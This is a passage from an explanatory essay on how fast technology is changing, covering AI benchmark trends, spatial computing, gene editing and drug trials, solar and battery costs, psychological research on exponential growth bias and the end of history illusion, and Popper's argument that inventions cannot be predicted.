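A second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them, much as a school can compare two exams if some pupils sat both. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

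Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its later analysis found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. From March 2023 to April 2024 the top score rose by only 1.4 points, and anyone who extended that trend would have badly underestimated gains over the next two years.

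The pace has held since GPT-5. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166, 16 points above GPT-5 after 13 months. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Lee also shows that the overall score obscures differences between fields. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

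A steady gain in points on the index can correspond to regular doublings of METR's time horizon. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months, which is about METR's own rate. The rates agree partly because forecasters derived the rule from models that METR had tested.

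### Is AI speeding itself up?

AI progress is harder to extrapolate if its doubling time keeps shrinking, which could happen if AI speeds up AI research. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether it does. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and were confident that it did not come from faster growth in computing power.

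Outsiders can't check most of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

Epoch's public scores allow a partial check of METR's estimate. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained about 22 a year, 1.7 times as many, which is close to METR's estimate. But the best score from any company rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 17 since. Anthropic was about three points behind OpenAI that autumn, so a good part of its speed-up was catching up, as Naam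 argues. Each score also has a margin of error of about three points, and the public index leaves out the unreleased models that METR saw. On this evidence, AI has probably begun to speed up its own development, but the scores don't yet show the pace of progress doubling across the industry.

### AI on real work

Naam mainly objects that the charts measure well-defined tasks. Google and OpenAI have tested AI on the work their own researchers ask it to do. From those results, Naam found that even after an adjustment in the models' favour, they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates built from the Epoch index and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer.

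Part of that gap comes from how the times are defined. METR's times come from people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the code works much faster, and Naam estimates that this makes a difference of up to tenfold, which still leaves a factor of three or four. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder work, the figures understate progress.

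OpenAI's data may explain how the benchmark trend and Naam's complaint can both be right. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If a curve like METR's is fitted to the two success rates for each month, with the task groups placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the length of task that the agents finish half the time rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours and 15 minutes, doubling every five months. The length they finish 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is only a sketch, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it fits users' common complaint that the agents manage remarkable things and still can't be trusted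 with small ones.

The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

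AI prices are also falling. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A firm that decides in September that a job is too expensive to automate may need to recalculate by Christmas. Such price changes affect ordinary planning more directly than most benchmark records do.

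### Spatial computing

Spatial computing covers headsets, smart glasses and software that place digital objects in the physical space around the wearer, such as a virtual screen that stays above a desk when the wearer turns away. Apple popularized the term with the Vision Pro, which went on sale in the United States in February 2024 for $3,499. The market research firm IDC estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 headsets that year and expected it to ship only 45,000 in the last quarter of 2025, usually the best quarter for consumer electronics.

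Cheaper headsets haven't made up for it. Meta sells most of the world's virtual reality headsets. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, estimated that worldwide shipments fell by 12% in 2024, the third annual fall in a row, and by a further 14% in the first half of 2025. Lack of money was not the constraint, since Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes the headsets, lost about $19 billion in 2025.

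Smart glasses are the exception, with sales growing very fast from a small base. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, sold about two million pairs of Meta glasses from late 2023 to the end of 2024, and more than seven million in 2025. Seven million pairs is still about 0.6% of the more than 1.2 billion smartphones shipped each year.

Most of those glasses, however, have a camera, speakers and an AI assistant that answers questions aloud, but no display. By the definition above they are hardly spatial computing, and their success is better evidence of demand for AI and good-looking frames than for spatial computing. Meta began selling a model with a small screen in one lens in September 2025, for $799, but that screen shows messages and directions and doesn't anchor virtual objects in the room.

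The main obstacles to spatial computing are physical. A convincing overlay needs bright displays, cameras, a fast processor and a battery, and the Vision Pro weighs more than 600 grams even without its separate battery pack. Ordinary-looking smart glasses weigh about 50 grams but leave out most of this hardware. People also need a reason to wear a headset for hours, and films and large virtual screens have not been enough for most buyers.

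So spatial computing gives the speed version of the thesis very little support. The field could still grow quickly if engineers fit good displays into light frames, but anyone who lists it beside AI as proof that everything is accelerating is relying on product launches rather than sales.

### Bioengineering

Bioengineering is the deliberate design or alteration of living things and the molecules they make. Its most quoted trend is the falling cost of reading a human genome, the roughly three billion letters of a person's DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated this cost at about $95 million in 2001 and about $525 in May 2022.

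The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen unevenly. Between October 2007 and October 2011, as laboratories adopted machines that read millions of fragments at once, it dropped from about $7.1 million to $7,700, halving roughly every five months. Between October 2015 and May 2022 it fell from about $1,245 to $525, halving only about every five years. Manufacturers have since advertised genomes for $200 and then for $80 to $100, but those prices usually cover only the chemicals, while the institute's figures also include staff, machines and analysis. Sequencing outpaced Moore's law only for a few years that ended more than a decade ago, though people still cite it as an example.

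DNA editing has progressed more strikingly. In November 2023, Britain approved Casgevy, the first medicine based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, and the United States did the same a month later. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, a laboratory edits them, and the patient has chemotherapy to make room before the cells are put back. The treatment costs $2.2 million in the United States. Vertex, which sells it, had treated only about 40 patients by the end of September 2025, nearly two years after approval.

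Personalised gene editing is newer still. In 2025 a Philadelphia team led by Kiran Musunuru and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood because of a rare mutation. They designed a treatment for that mutation, tested it and gave him the first dose within about six months. He improved, could eat more protein and went home that summer. One patient without a comparison group can't show how well a treatment works in general, but the case does show that a tailor-made drug can be ready about six months after diagnosis when the disease is deadly and the regulator is willing. Later that year US Food and Drug Administration officials proposed a route to approve such treatments on evidence from a handful of patients.

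Almost every other medicine has to go through three phases of clinical trials, first for safety, then for signs that it works, then for proof in large numbers of people. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade group, analyzed trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that about 52% of drugs passed the first phase, 29% the second and 58% the third, and that regulators approved 91% of those submitted to them. Multiplying these rates shows that about 8% of drugs entering trials were approved. Those drugs took an average of 10.5 years.

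On these numbers, faster laboratory work would have a limited effect. If AI cut the search for a new drug from four years to one, the whole path would shrink from 14.5 years to 11.5, or by about a fifth. AI would help far more if it picked better drugs. If it doubled the success rate in the second phase, where most drugs fail, about 16% would reach patients instead of 8%. There is early evidence that AI can pick better drugs. In June 2025 Insilico Medicine reported in *Nature Medicine* a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI had helped choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, and a larger one will take years.

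Part of the delay is biological, because a drug meant to prevent heart attacks over five years needs about five years of observation, however quickly AI designed it.

### Energy

Prices for energy technology have fallen steeply, but the physical energy system has changed much more slowly. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that a kilowatt-hour from a new large solar plant cost about 42 US cents in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024, a fall of about 90%. The cost barely changed from 2023 to 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 8% less than a year earlier and less than a tenth of the 2010 price. The average price of packs for grid storage fell 45% over the same year, to about $70 per kilowatt-hour.

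The price of solar panels has fallen fairly regularly, by about a fifth each time the world's cumulative production has doubled, because manufacturers gain experience and factories get bigger. Each doubling takes more panels than the last, so the price falls quickly only while installations keep growing quickly.

Rapid growth in solar power may not continue. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 597 gigawatts of new solar capacity worldwide in 2024, a third more than in 2023. China alone added a record 315 gigawatts in 2025, but its solar industry association forecast only 180 to 240 gigawatts for 2026, after the government ended guaranteed prices for new projects. This policy change was enough to reverse the trend, even though panels were as cheap as ever.

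Solar supplied 6.9% of the world's electricity in 2024 and 8.8% in the first half of 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember. That is fast growth for an energy source, but fossil fuels still supplied 59% in 2024. Power stations last for decades, and owners seldom scrap ones that work. If owners replaced plants only when they wore out after 40 years, they would replace 2.5% of the fleet each year, and half the old plants would still be running after 20 years, however cheap solar became. Electricity demand is also growing, and clean sources met only about four-fifths of the increase in 2024, so the world burned more fossil fuel for power than in 2023.

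New power plants are also taking longer to connect to the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects built between 2000 and 2007 typically took less than two years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, while those built between 2018 and 2024 took more than four.

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms as the sun does, would be a more radical change. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules out, the first such experiment to release more energy than the light delivered. By 2025 the record was 8.6 megajoules. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the facility is still far from producing power. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, has aimed to run a reactor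 with a net energy gain in 2027, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity.

### Do the fields speed each other up?

If advances in one field speed up the others, the combined effect could be much harder to foresee than any single trend.

Genome design is a good example of this. Cheap sequencing filled public databases with DNA from a vast range of organisms. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used that data to train Evo, an AI model that learned the patterns of DNA much as a language model learns the patterns of text. In September 2025 a team there reported using Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which outcompeted the natural virus used as the template. The work needed both AI and bioengineering. It is still far from designing genomes for larger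 organisms, since the template virus has about 5,400 letters of DNA and a human has three billion.

Fast growth in AI can also slow change in energy. In January 2025 Georgia Power, the largest electricity company in the US state of Georgia, forecast that demand would grow by about 8 gigawatts in six years, mostly because of data centres. It could not build enough new supply in time, so it proposed to keep running coal units that it had planned to retire, and the state's regulators approved the plan that July. AI may help engineers find better battery materials or run power networks more efficiently, but a new material doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection.

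| Field | Measure | Recent rate | Main bottleneck | What people see in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Task time horizon; Epoch's index | Doubles about every four months; about 15 points a year | Reliability, and work that nobody can check automatically | Chatbots, and tools that write text and code |
| Spatial computing | Shipments | Headsets falling; Meta's smart glasses above seven million in 2025 | Weight, price and too few reasons to wear a headset | A few people in camera glasses |
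| Bioengineering | Cost of a genome; share of drugs that pass trials | Cost halved about every five years from 2015 to 2022; about 8% of drugs pass | Trials that take about ten years | Cheaper genetic tests, and a few very expensive cures |
| Energy | Battery price; solar's share of electricity | Packs 8% cheaper in 2025; share up from 6.9% to 8.8% | Long-lived plant and slow grid connections | Solar panels and electric cars, with the same sockets at home |

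## Why do people find fast change hard to imagine?

It is easy to extend even the fastest of these trends, for example by doubling METR's task time horizon every four months to get a figure for 2029. It is much harder to say what an ordinary office would look like if that figure turned out to be right. Imagining a future means picturing it in detail, while predicting it means assigning it a probability, and people can be good at one and bad at the other.

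An actuary can predict closely how many of 100,000 sixty-year-olds will die next year without picturing a single death. In 1945 the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that satellites in high orbits could relay radio signals around the world, and engineers launched the first ones within twenty years. But he pictured crewed stations. Radio equipment then ran on glass valves that burned out and needed replacing, and the transistor was not invented until 1947. By contrast, E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* describes people who live alone in small rooms and talk through glowing plates. Many readers recognised that life in 2020, but Forster gave it no date or probability, so nobody could have planned around it.

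A vivid picture can even make a prediction worse. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group, which had the story of an invasion to picture, gave a typical answer of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group, even though an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

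People who can't picture 2035 often wrongly conclude that nobody can predict anything about it. Only forecasters' records can show how accurate their predictions are. Psychologists have found several reasons why people fail to picture the future.

### Misjudged exponential growth

If something doubles every four months, a person who sees the first doubling and expects it to grow by the same amount each time will soon far underestimate it.

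| Months | Actual size | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |
| 36 | 512 | 10 |

Starting from a one-hour task, the straight line reaches a long working day after three years, while the true figure is nearly 13 working weeks.

Learning from the mistake doesn't help much if the person keeps drawing straight lines. If she redraws her line every year from the latest four months' gain, she will expect two and a half times as much in a year's time and get eight times as much. The next year she will be wrong by the same factor. Every year it will seem to her that progress has just sped up, although the growth rate never changed, which fits Altman's remark about how progress looks from inside.

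In the classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose from 3 in 1970 to 148 in 1974, multiplying by about 2.7 every year, and asked for its value in 1979. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but nine in ten participants answered less than half of that. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summed up the earlier results in a simple model. People continue the series as exponential growth, but they use less than a fifth of the true exponent. If a quantity doubles at each step, they guess that it grows by at most about 15% a step. Over nine steps, that gives about 3.5 times the starting size, which is even worse than the straight line in the table. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that showing people more of the series did not help.

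One objection is that nobody told the participants the pollution would keep growing at that rate. Someone who expected a government to step in, or the growth to level off, could reasonably answer far below 22,000. So the 1975 result combines errors in arithmetic with participants' expectations about what would happen.

In March 2020, when Covid had closed Switzerland's schools and most of its shops, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested how well 459 Swiss university students from outside science and engineering understood exponential growth. Some were told that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and asked to estimate the number after 30 days without a calculator. The question gave the growth rate, so students could only get the arithmetic wrong. The answer is about a million, but the median student said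 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. Adding the first day's increase every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600, so the typical student did only slightly better than someone who assumed linear growth.

Americans also misjudged growth that had already happened. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

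The bias also shows up in household finances. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, found that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used older surveys that asked Americans what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A person who says $1,200 may well answer 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays the loan gradually and has the full $1,000 for only the first month. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences. But much of the error in the loan question comes from forgetting that the loan shrinks, so it tests people's grasp of compounding less directly than the Swiss experiment.

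### The end of history illusion

People also seem to expect too little change in themselves. For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a French television show. In the first study, 7,519 people took a short personality test, then were randomly assigned to answer it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they thought they would ten years later. The researchers compared the changes that, say, 30-year-olds predicted with those that 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. The same pattern appeared for values, such as the importance of success or security, and for preferences, such as favourite music and best friend.

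They also tried to measure the illusion in dollars. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said they would pay $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago perform the following week.

People may misremember how much they changed in the past, so the researchers compared their results with a separate sample of 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. In the French sample, the figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. This suggests that people remembered past change fairly accurately but predicted too little future change. The two surveys used different tests, however, so the comparison is rough.

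Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, raised a more damaging objection, which he credited to a blog post. Suppose everyone scores 4 out of 7 for extraversion today, and in ten years half will score 3 and half will score 5, but nobody knows which way they will go. The best single guess for each person is 4, so a sensible group predicts no change, but everyone changes by a point. The researchers measured the size of changes and ignored their direction, so this group would appear to have the illusion.

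Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without telling them to guess, and the gap remained. The problem can still arise in the study of preferences, even though a best friend is either the same or different. Suppose that each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing. The best answer to every question is then "the same", so a well-informed person predicts no changes but on average goes through two. Participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers collapsed into two categories. When they used the full scale, which lets people express doubt, the measured effect remained but was only about a third as large.

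Jarrett also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because someone asked about an old favourite band may have heard its disappointing later albums or already seen it five times.

The best test is to follow the same people over time, as Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) did in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, with 155 American students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. On average, the students changed more than they had predicted, and the gap came mostly from those who got worse. In the first study, students whose personality scores fell by 12 points on a 100-point scale had expected a rise of nearly 4, while students whose scores rose by 13 had expected almost 8. The students expected to improve rather than stay the same, and they overlooked the chance that they would decline.

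Even this finding may be partly an artefact of noisy measurement. If someone rates herself 70 for openness one day and 74 the next, the four-point difference counts as change even though she hasn't changed. This noise inflates measured change but not predictions. Molouki and colleagues found the overall pattern on every measure except a ten-item personality test, which gave steadier scores than their other personality test when people retook them after two weeks.

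The result was the opposite for life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed American adults over three waves of a long-running survey and found that most people either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. After a reply from Quoidbach's team, Busseri and Harris (2020) attributed the disagreement to a difference in measurement, since they had looked at the direction of change and Quoidbach's team had looked at its absolute size.

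People underestimate how much personality changes, but it would be a stretch to apply this to technology. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, and the participants ranked personality below nearly everything else. Data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that personality changes about as much as income, health or life satisfaction, and often more. The researchers conclude that the misconception seems to be unique to personality. If people don't underestimate how much their own incomes change, there is little reason to assume they underestimate how much technology does.

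### Futures made from memories

Quoidbach and colleagues suggest a cause of the illusion that could apply more widely. Imagining the future is harder than remembering the past because it means constructing something new rather than reconstructing something that happened. People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so they may take the difficulty of imagining a change as a sign that it is unlikely.

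The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis have a theory about why imagining the future is hard. They propose that the brain stores past experiences as separable pieces, such as people, places and objects, and imagines events by recombining them. Addis, Wong and Schacter tested this in 2007 in *Remembering the past and imagining the future*. They gave people in a brain scanner a cue word and asked them to recall an event from their past or imagine one in their future. Much of the same brain network was active in both tasks, including part of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories.

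The overlap in brain activity between remembering and imagining can't show that imagination needs memory, but patients with brain damage offer stronger evidence. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and his colleagues asked five people with amnesia from hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach. Most described disconnected fragments, with little sense of a surrounding place.

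If Schacter and Addis are right, a person who imagines a kitchen in 2045 starts with kitchens she has known and changes some parts. That works well when the future is a rearrangement of the present, but it fails when the future contains something she has no parts for, as when Clarke staffed his satellites with repair crews. The experiments are about personal events, usually a few years away at most, and nobody has shown that engineers or forecasters are limited in the same way when they think about whole technologies. Engineers and forecasters can also reason from physical laws and numbers, without imagining a scene.

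### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future*, first published in 1962, Clarke sorted experts' bad predictions into failures of nerve and failures of imagination.

In a failure of nerve, an expert has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. Clarke's best-known case is Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, who argued at the start of the twentieth century that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could produce a practical flying machine. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Another is the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. The Apollo rockets weighed about 3,000 tons and brought back a capsule of more than five tons, so his estimate was wrong by a factor of millions. The fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with the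 speed it must reach, so a few pessimistic assumptions about engines can compound into a wildly excessive estimate.

A failure of imagination happens when an expert reasons correctly from what people know but doesn't allow for a crucial fact that is still undiscovered. The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. He was right that nobody could fetch a sample, but around 1860 chemists and physicists worked out how to identify elements from the light they give off or absorb, and astronomers soon applied this to the stars. Clarke also gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus but dismissed the idea of getting useful power from it. Rutherford died in 1937, a year before the discovery of nuclear fission.

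Clarke chose his cases because the experts had been wrong. He leaves out the people who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines, so his examples don't show how often confident scepticism fails. They do show that better reasoning can prevent only some of these errors. Newcomb and Campbell needed to follow their own facts more boldly, but Comte lacked a discovery that hadn't yet been made.

### Old limits, and ways around them

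These limits are not new. Comte wrote before the telegraph was in commercial use, and Wagenaar and Sagaria ran their experiment before most people had seen a personal computer. Difficulty imagining 2035 is therefore not by itself a sign of a break with the past.

The error does grow with the pace of change, though. For something that grows by 2% a year, like American productivity, a straight line and the true curve differ by about a tenth of a percentage point after three years, so the bias is harmless. For something that doubles every two years, as computer chips did for decades, the straight line falls about a fifth short over the same period. For something that doubles every four months, the true figure is 51 times the straight-line estimate. People can safely ignore the bias in most of life, but it causes serious errors when they deal with AI or an epidemic.

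Doing the arithmetic corrects people's misjudgments of growth at any speed, and sometimes rewording the question is enough. Schonger and Sele gave other students the same epidemic, but either expressed its growth as a doubling time or reversed the question to ask how long the country would take to reach a million cases.

| How the growth was described | What students had to estimate | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
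|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Thirty days is a natural guess, which could have made the estimates in the last two rows look more accurate. But when the students made estimates for a slower rate of growth, where the correct answer was 80 days, their median was 90 with the daily percentage and exactly 80 with the doubling time. Doubling times also make AI progress fairly easy to estimate. If a 40-hour task horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in a little under two years, because a fiftyfold rise takes between five and six doublings.

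Breaking the problem into steps also helps. In one experiment, Lammers and colleagues told all participants how many infections there were and that the number doubled every three days. Those who had to estimate four intermediate points before giving a figure for 15 days ahead gave answers 173% higher than those who estimated only the final figure, and they were more willing to support social distancing. In another experiment, a three-sentence warning about the bias improved people's estimates, but the warning also included the doubling time, so it isn't clear which of the two caused the improvement. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about the bias still drastically underestimated the growth.

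Graphs can make fast change easier to understand, but the choice of scale matters. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately, so the difficulty lies with curves. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, predictions were worst on ordinary scales and close to correct on logarithmic ones. But *The exponential growth bias in graphs* describes an experiment with a short lesson for people from the humanities and the formal sciences, in which a scale that didn't suit the context strongly distorted how they read the data. For some trends, an even simpler option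 is to show a decrease. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people judge shrinking quantities much better than growing ones, so a cost that keeps halving may be easier to grasp than an output per dollar that keeps doubling.

Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people overestimate their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet. As a result, they have too little interest in tools that would help them.

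A correct calculation also doesn't show whether the trend will last. The participants who worked through Lammers's steps were learning to expect a 32-fold rise in 15 days. But known cases in the United States rose only a little more than threefold between the end of March 2020 and the middle of April, from roughly 200,000 to about 640,000, because lockdowns and caution had slowed the spread. Someone who had extended the curve correctly would have overestimated the number of cases by a factor of ten.

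## Can inventions be predicted before they are made?

Comte could not have foreseen how astronomers would learn what stars are made of, because nobody had yet discovered the method. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this kind of ignorance was unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that predicting the course of history is logically impossible. If he was right, neither better arithmetic nor a better imagination could ever reveal all of the future.

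### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict history from its laws or patterns. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, he had worked out his main objections by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. By 1957 he believed he had refuted it, in five steps:

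1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is misconceived.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific knowledge. Popper defended this claim by saying that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

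In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre tells a story about someone in the Old Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. To predict an invention in full detail, you need to have the idea already.

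Popper admitted that his short defence was not a proof. He published a formal proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), which concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a computer could predict tomorrow's results today only by doing tomorrow's work today. An outsider can sometimes do better. For example, a laboratory that has kept a discovery secret can make a good guess at what its rival will find next year. But Popper extended the proof to whole societies of predictors, and there is no outsider to predict what humanity as a whole will discover.

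*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) traces Popper's confidence to his belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too messy for long-range prediction. MacIntyre's example would hold even if the world ran like a clock, because describing the wheel would still mean inventing it.

### What the argument leaves open

Knowledge shapes some parts of history much more than others. McDonough's example is antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. By contrast, the number of seventy-year-olds in 2050 depends mostly on how many people are 46 today. Popper wrote that his argument applies only as far as new knowledge influences events, and that it allows conditional forecasts, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen if a government cuts a particular tax.

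Popper's argument supports the claim that nobody can predict what people will discover, but not that nobody can predict how much they will discover and when. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners did not know the sequence of the human genome, but they expected to read it within 15 years. They announced in 2003 that they had essentially finished.

McDonough illustrates Popper's argument with Thomas Malthus, who warned in 1798 that population would outrun food. McDonough says Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, which is true of details such as artificial fertiliser. But Malthus's mistake was about a rate: he assumed that food production could grow at best by a fixed amount in each period, while population grew exponentially. He could logically have assumed that farmers would keep finding ways to raise output faster than that, without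 saying how.

Predictions can also include some of an invention's details. In 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton proposed a television system that used cathode-ray tubes both to capture the picture and to display it. He couldn't make it work, and nobody demonstrated all-electronic television until the late 1920s. Under MacIntyre's argument, Campbell-Swinton would count as an inventor, but a planner in 1908 would have found his idea a useful forecast. Clarke's satellites are a similar case. Much of what people will use in twenty years may already exist as an idea, a prototype or an expensive product. Predicting which of these will succeed is hard but not logically impossible.

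Popper's argument also allows forecasts of costs, because a forecaster can expect battery prices to fall without knowing which chemistry will make them cheaper. Only their past record can show how accurate such forecasts are. Needs are easy to foresee too, but a need doesn't guarantee a solution. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine against the AIDS virus ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, no regulator has approved one.

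Physical limits let people make some confident forecasts about the distant future. A radio message to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are, and no future engineer is likely to shorten that. Future physics might overturn the limit on the speed of signals, but much of what people know now will survive. Forecasts about what engineers can build are much easier to get wrong. Newcomb was confident in his forecast about flying machines, but the physics of his day did not forbid them.

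The blog post raises the question of how futurists like Kurzweil would respond to Popper. Popper's argument doesn't undermine Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power per dollar, because they don't specify which ideas will make it possible. Kurzweil's descriptions of life after those ideas arrive are much more vulnerable to the argument.

### Too many combinations to try

Many new technologies are combinations of old ones, which is a second reason they are hard to foresee. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur says that technologies come from combining existing building blocks and, occasionally, from using a newly discovered phenomenon. An extract from his book, *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, gives the example of the triode vacuum tube, an early electronic component that over about four decades became the key part in a series of technologies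 that led to both radio and modern computing.

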